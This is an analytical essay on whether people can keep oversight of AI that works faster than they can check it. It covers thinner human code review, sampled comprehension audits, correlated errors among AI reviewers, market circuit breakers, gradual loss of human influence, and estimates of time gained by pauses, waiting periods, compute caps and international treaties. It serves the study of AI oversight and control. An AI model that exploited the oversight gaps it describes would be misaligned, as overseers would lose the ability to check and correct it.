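*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 code changes made by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of its code changes as written by AI.

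| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly code changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Total output grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level because more developers were making changes. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

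For every 100 changes the company used to make, it was now making 310. Based on the shares in the table, about 26 of the extra 210 got a written comment from a person, 96 got a person's approval without comment, and 88 got no human review. The number of changes that no other person had looked at rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

Even so, developers did not later undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence about slower kinds of damage. Developers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

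The study doesn't show whether people were still in control of the code. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line or none, and the records look the same. When people did review AI-written changes, they wrote about 9 per cent more comments than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, which doesn't suggest that they were approving them carelessly. The company also adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limit on its AI spending, so other firms may not see such a large shift.

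### Thinner review and a way to sample it

Open-source AI projects show a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code reviews at 224 organisations in early 2024 with reviews up to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36 per cent on changes that showed signs of AI use.

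With 2.8 times as much code and 46 per cent as many comments per line, the number of comments per contributor would have risen by roughly a third. This suggests that reviewers had not given up but were spreading their attention more thinly. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer obvious faults.

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test whether their staff understand what they are building. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until they could.

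If a share p of all the work would fail such an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99 per cent chance. The formula doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so 17 audits are as effective for 100,000 pieces of work as for 1,000. Sampling, unlike reading everything, can therefore keep up with exponential growth in the amount of work.

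Random auditing works only for common problems, though. If one piece of work in 10,000 is dangerous, 17 random audits have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of including a dangerous piece. Auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of picking at random. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company.

### Ideas that wait to be tested

In science, work often piles up at the experiment stage. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data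 collection.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and it relied on the scientists' own estimates. It also didn't examine whether the hypotheses waiting to be tested were any good, as Codreanu says in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. If most of them are poor, little would be lost by leaving them untested.

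People keep control by default when a hypothesis has to be tested before anyone can use it, even if the backlog grows and results are delayed. The software company's changes, by contrast, went into use without review. The danger begins when an organisation decides the delay is too long and starts acting on results that nobody has checked.

It is hard to tell whether scientists are already doing this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when a request called for more expertise. They could also have checked other answers in a notebook or a laboratory without telling ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employed or paid all three researchers.

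### Using AI to check AI

AI might check AI's work when people don't have time to. This works best when there is a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and mathematics has one. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a computer language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel isn't an AI, and no argument, however persuasive, can make it accept a bad step. A person still has to make sure that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant. That usually means reading a small fraction of what the computer checks, so output can double many times with little increase in human work.

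*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a similar method for other sciences. An AI lists the assumptions behind its argument, a human researcher approves or rejects each one, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the approved ones. This would catch faulty reasoning but not false assumptions. For example, Lean could confirm how much of a drug reaches the blood if the body absorbs it at a certain rate, but only measurements could establish that rate. The list could also grow so long that people would approve assumptions as hastily as the company's reviewers approved code.

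Ordinary software falls between a proof and an experiment in how easily it can be checked. A computer can run a program and compare its output with known answers, but only for the cases someone thought to test. AI can help by producing work that people can check quickly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) proposes that AI tools supply a small set of sample data with each piece of code, so that a scientist can see what the code does to the data. The tools could also show which checks have been run and which haven't.

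People have to trust the verdicts of AI reviewers, like those that covered 84 per cent of changes at the software company. If two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If both miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. AI models often learn from similar data by similar methods, so they probably miss many of the same faults. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) makes the same point about science, where agreement among AI models is not independent verification.

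AI review can still be useful. People miss faults too, especially when they have twice as many changes to read. The share of changes that were later undone stayed steady, which suggests that the company's mixture of human and AI review caught ordinary bugs about as well as before. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding at companies building the most advanced AI. They are right that the burden of proof should be higher there, because a flaw in how a company trains a model can be hard to detect afterwards and hard to fix.

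Experiments can't settle some questions, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system or whether a line of research is worth ten years of someone's life. An AI can point out arguments that a person has missed, but a second AI's agreement is only another opinion. If people hand such decisions to AI because they are short of time, no later result will show them they were wrong.

### Markets that move in seconds

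Computers were making share-trading decisions too fast for people to follow long before current AI. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on the official investigation to describe how it started. At 2:32 pm, a large investor used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

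Other firms' programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 1,900 a second, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the volume without adding real buyers, and the selling program was supposed to sell faster when volume rose. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell, so a crash of this kind can happen without any program malfunctioning.

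At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, its price stabilised and then began to rise. The selling program kept running for several more minutes, so the recovery didn't come from someone finding it and switching it off. People had regained some control through a rule they had written in advance, but five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was wrong. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which gave the investigators' full findings, didn't come out until 30 September.

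The pause covered only that one contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Within weeks, regulators approved a trial of five-minute pauses in trading any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent in five minutes.

American exchanges also have halts for the whole market, which they first adopted in 1988. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again if it falls by 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as covid spread, including one second after the market opened on 16 March.

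*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that these halts calmed the market and did no harm. The exchanges that run the halts wrote the report, with advice from trading firms, so they were judging their own system. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of detailed trading records, also found that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although prices swung more just after it reopened. The halts didn't stop the index from ending 16 March down 12 per cent, but the bad news was real, so there was no reason it shouldn't fall.

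A badly designed trading halt can worsen a market fall. In January 2016, China introduced a system that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports that China scrapped it within days, after it halted trading twice. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped, which traders call the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges looked for this effect in the American halts of 2020 and found that traders had instead held back just before them.

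Halting one part of a system can disturb another. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed trading at the market's opening in nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which themselves trade like shares. Without those shares' prices, it was hard to tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices fell so fast that they set off 1,278 more halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

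Automatic stops suit trading because exchanges can measure prices continuously, halt all trading on their own systems, and usually close for 15 minutes without much harm. An AI that edits a company's records may have no single number that shows when it is going wrong. If an AI that helps run a power grid stops, someone or something else has to take over at once, because people need electricity. A pause is also much less useful if nobody on the staff understands the system well enough to decide what to do next.

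### Gradual loss of influence

People need a sign that something has gone wrong before they call a halt, and there may be none if they lose influence slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary economic and political incentives could cause this slow loss, without a sudden advance in AI or any hostile system. They think it could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

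The argument's premise is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and armies need soldiers, so people can get something in return by threatening to strike, leave or refuse to fight. If AI does most of the work, these threats lose their force, even if nobody's legal rights change.

Competition makes it hard to keep people checking AI's work. A company that waits for people to check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in one institution can also spread to another, even when each step is a sensible choice for whoever makes it. If companies need few workers, a government may come to get most of its taxes from those companies instead of from wages, which would give it more reason to listen to them than to the public.

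*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. The objection has some force, because AI depends on investment, supply chains and stable government, and mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt all of these. But an interruption might come too late or cause its own crisis, so it isn't much of a safeguard.

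Another objection is that people have influence for reasons other than being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Laws, property and votes could protect everyone in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people, including the pensioners' own children, to do the work and enforce the laws. No society has yet tried to keep its institutions accountable to people it doesn't need, although some states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes are a discouraging comparison.

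Delegating work is also different from losing control of it. Ministers rely on civil servants and passengers rely on pilots, and few people would call either a catastrophe. People keep control as long as they can still find out how the work is going and take it back if they're unhappy with it. The software company employed hundreds of developers who could presumably have gone back to writing code themselves. That would get harder if they forgot how the system worked, or if the company stopped hiring people who could learn it.

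Scientists' use of AI shows how influence can shift to AI without anyone giving up authority. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, and Gamble reports that about half of those in the Codreanu survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. The scientists still decide, but they choose from options that AI proposed. This is far from humanity losing control of its future, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how far such a process has gone.

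The argument doesn't require exponential growth. If institutions serve people mainly because they need them, slow automation could weaken people's position as surely as fast automation. Faster automation leaves people less time to notice the change and respond while they still have the power to.

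## How much time would slowing development buy?

If AI moves too fast for lawmakers and supervisors, an obvious remedy is to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. In November, Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks, which forecasters calculated would postpone dangerous AI by two or three days.

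### Why delays shrink

Delaying one activity delays AI's abilities by the same amount only if everything else stops too. While a company's training run waits, researchers keep improving their methods and builders keep installing chips. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 1.6 times as much effective compute as it would have had on schedule. The company still loses six weeks' use of the new model, including for research, but the extra effective compute makes up for much of the delay. If a rival was going to build the dangerous system first, the delay may not change when that system arrives at all.

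Even a complete pause in research delays progress by less than the length of the pause if chips keep accumulating. Suppose, as Gan (2026) does in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that a company is 18 months from some level of ability, its compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Research capacity then doubles every year, and the work done between months a and b is proportional to 2^(b/12) − 2^(a/12). Without a pause, the company needs 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of work. If it first pauses for a year, it finishes when 2^(b/12) − 2 = 1.83, which gives b = 12 × log₂ 3.83, or 23.2 months. That is about five months later than the original 18.

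| Length of pause | Research time afterwards | Finishes in month | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 | 0 |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 20.4 | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

A pause delays the finish more if it comes later. If the company stops for a year at month 15, it finishes 10.6 months late, because the extra chips can speed up only the last three months of work. But timing a pause this late requires knowing how close the dangerous level is. The delay would also be longer if investors responded to the pause by buying fewer chips, and would be the full year if the stock of chips stopped growing.

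### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models too, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

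Amodei had made the general case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. But he considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that it can be built safely.

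In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Comparing the delay with those gaps is a fair way to measure what Anthropic could lose, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but it shows little about how much time everyone else gains.

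The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities would be two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The group's model, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that the model has two stages. AI first takes over the coding. Later it acquires superhuman "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and research speeds up again. According to ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), the model assumes that compute grows by about 180 per cent a year whatever happens, and that research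 taste improves quickly, by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Most progress therefore comes from research, which continues while pretraining is paused.

The estimate would be higher if Anthropic also stopped its smaller experiments, or gave the idle chips to customers instead of researchers. Losing 100 people from capabilities work should slow research somewhat, but the estimate covers only the pretraining delay. If researchers can learn some things only from a full-size run, postponing that run would slow progress more than estimated. Even so, a single six-week delay could hardly postpone anything by more than about six weeks.

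The date itself is far less certain than that. In ronbodkin's variant of the model, AI is slower to learn which results will matter in real use. That one change delays AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

### Waiting periods and limits on compute

Anthropic's other step may gain more time, if it lasts. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Waiting would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next.

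Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because when a new model starts helping later, its successor also arrives later. The delay doesn't grow much further because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that this proposal wouldn't gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

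Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach a critical level, as Häggström supposes, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each wait.

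To enforce a waiting period on internal deployment, an auditor must know which model a company's researchers are using. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that companies file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, before the waiting period begins. The proposal lets training continue, because delaying it would create an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that the company could use all at once when training resumed.

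A cap on the compute used for capabilities research slows that research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute this way. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. On Gan's assumption about compute and research speed, cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent would roughly halve the speed of research. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research.

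The cap depends on honest accounting. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Some experiments would be hard to classify because they improve both safety and capability, and a company could hide research by renting chips elsewhere. Dean and Larsen (2026), writing on the proposal's website, accept that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

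A cap on AI R&D compute would slow progress at once, while a rule against using recent models would matter more once AI does most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favor combining the two if that is politically feasible.

### An agreement with a clock

A rule in one country leaves its rivals free to continue, which is the problem Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering, where capability F is 0, and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, where F is 1:

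speed of F = φ(F) · (xK)^½

K is total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the help AI gives researchers, which rises tenfold over the period. At full speed the period takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability range and only about three on the second. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half.

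Verification therefore has to be working long before AI development seems close to finished. Inspectors who visited every three months could find a secret programme half finished on one visit and complete on the next.

Gan then adds a second country, six months behind the first, that initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can't pause alone for longer than that without losing its lead.

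If both countries pause, the gap in ability stays the same, but their chips keep accumulating. A follower that secretly resumes research after a one-year pause has four times as much compute as it had at the start, and after a two-year pause it has 16 times as much. The extra compute lets it catch up faster, so the leader has less time to discover the breach and respond.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it |
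|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column is m, the rate per month at which monitoring would detect an ongoing breach. The chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a breach that succeeds and 1 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

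m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)) / w = 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation compared with a race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that gain justifies a rate of at most 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when w has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring costs each country more than it gains from cooperating.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Either a two-month delay in responding or compute that doubles every three months brings the end of the agreement forward to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

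Deterrence also provides weak protection in this model. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breach isn't worth trying on average, but it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, far more than either country would pay for.

The exact number of months means little, since Gan says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. A follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the leader for a while, but the leader would still finish first. The direction of the result is more reliable, because more chips do shorten the time it takes to break out. A treaty should therefore limit the growth of compute as well as its use, since that time would stop shrinking if the stock of chips were fixed.

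The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a treaty of this kind. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited centres. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example could last on its original terms.

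| Proposal | Time gained | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | One company's decision |
| 14-day wait before research use | 2 to 5 weeks | A company that keeps to it for every new model |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | A law and auditors inside companies |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute | About a year | Audited records of nearly all computing |
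| Plan A | A five-year pause, if it holds | Agreement between rival powers, chip counts and inspections |

All these figures except the last come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they share its assumptions. The figure for Plan A is an aim, not an estimate.

### What slowing down could cost

Delaying AI also delays any good it would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would result in three million more deaths.

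That is a very large number of people, but it is about 0.04 per cent of those now alive. If we count only the lives of people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the extra time would reduce the risk at all. A cap that moves chips from research to customers would also preserve many of the benefits of existing models.

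In Gan's model, two of the rules that make a country's own AI safer raise the danger for the world if a rival keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, and a rule that researchers must use older models raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. A 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research, lowers the chance to 29 per cent. But these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance is 99 per cent in a race and 94 per cent after the pause.

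Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from or steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter chip controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Both replies support a slowdown of months. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, but China would have to take part in one that long.

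Slowing down could also concentrate power. A limit on training may protect the companies already in front, and a government that can inspect every data centre can use what it learns against opponents. When a company keeps using a model it withholds from the public, its staff have abilities that nobody else can check or match. Published rules and outside auditors would reduce these dangers, but a strict treaty would still give inspectors and the officials who oversee them a great deal of power.

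### Speeding up defences instead

Society could also gain time by preparing faster, which would not require any agreement from rivals. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software, vaccines and air filtration. For a given threat, this can be as good as a delay. In the earlier example of a cyberattack, if AI helped the organisations that started late to strengthen their networks in six months instead of a year, they would be exposed for at most four and a half months instead of up to ten and a half.

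Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models something similar for the danger of losing control of AI. A company moves compute from serving customers to early safety research and leaves capabilities research unchanged. AI's abilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger starts smaller. Those starting figures are assumptions, as is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. A remaining risk of 51 per cent would be a strong argument for slowing down as well.

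Defences work best against threats that people understand. Engineers know how to repair a software flaw, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably safe, so more money may not produce the answer sooner. Buterin himself later proposed preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

### The nanotechnology moratorium

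In the early 2000s, people called for a halt to nanotechnology for two different reasons. Bill Joy wanted scientists to give up research that could lead to self-copying machines, along with the most dangerous work in genetics and robotics. He called this "relinquishment" and modelled it on the ban on biological weapons, with inspections and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work. ETC Group, whose concern was more immediate, asked governments in *The Big Down* (2003) to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had assessed the effects on health, the environment and society.

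No major government halted nanotechnology research. In December 2003 the United States passed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for it over four years. Britain's scientific academies rejected a general moratorium in 2004, but recommended banning the use of loose nanoparticles to clean up polluted land and water until researchers knew more about the risks.

The self-copying machines never arrived because nobody found a way to carry out the chemistry reliably and most of the money went to materials and electronics that could be sold sooner, not because anyone relinquished them. Drexler complained in 2004 that leaders of the American programme had shut out molecular manufacturing, partly because they feared the public would associate the whole field with runaway replicators. If he was right, Joy's warning may have slowed the research a little by making it disreputable. But this is unlikely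 to be why the machines were never built, since other countries were free to try.

Unlike a ban on assemblers, ETC Group's moratorium would have held back real products, such as sunscreens and coatings, and might have made companies test them sooner. A pause in AI would be more like the moratorium, because AI systems already exist.
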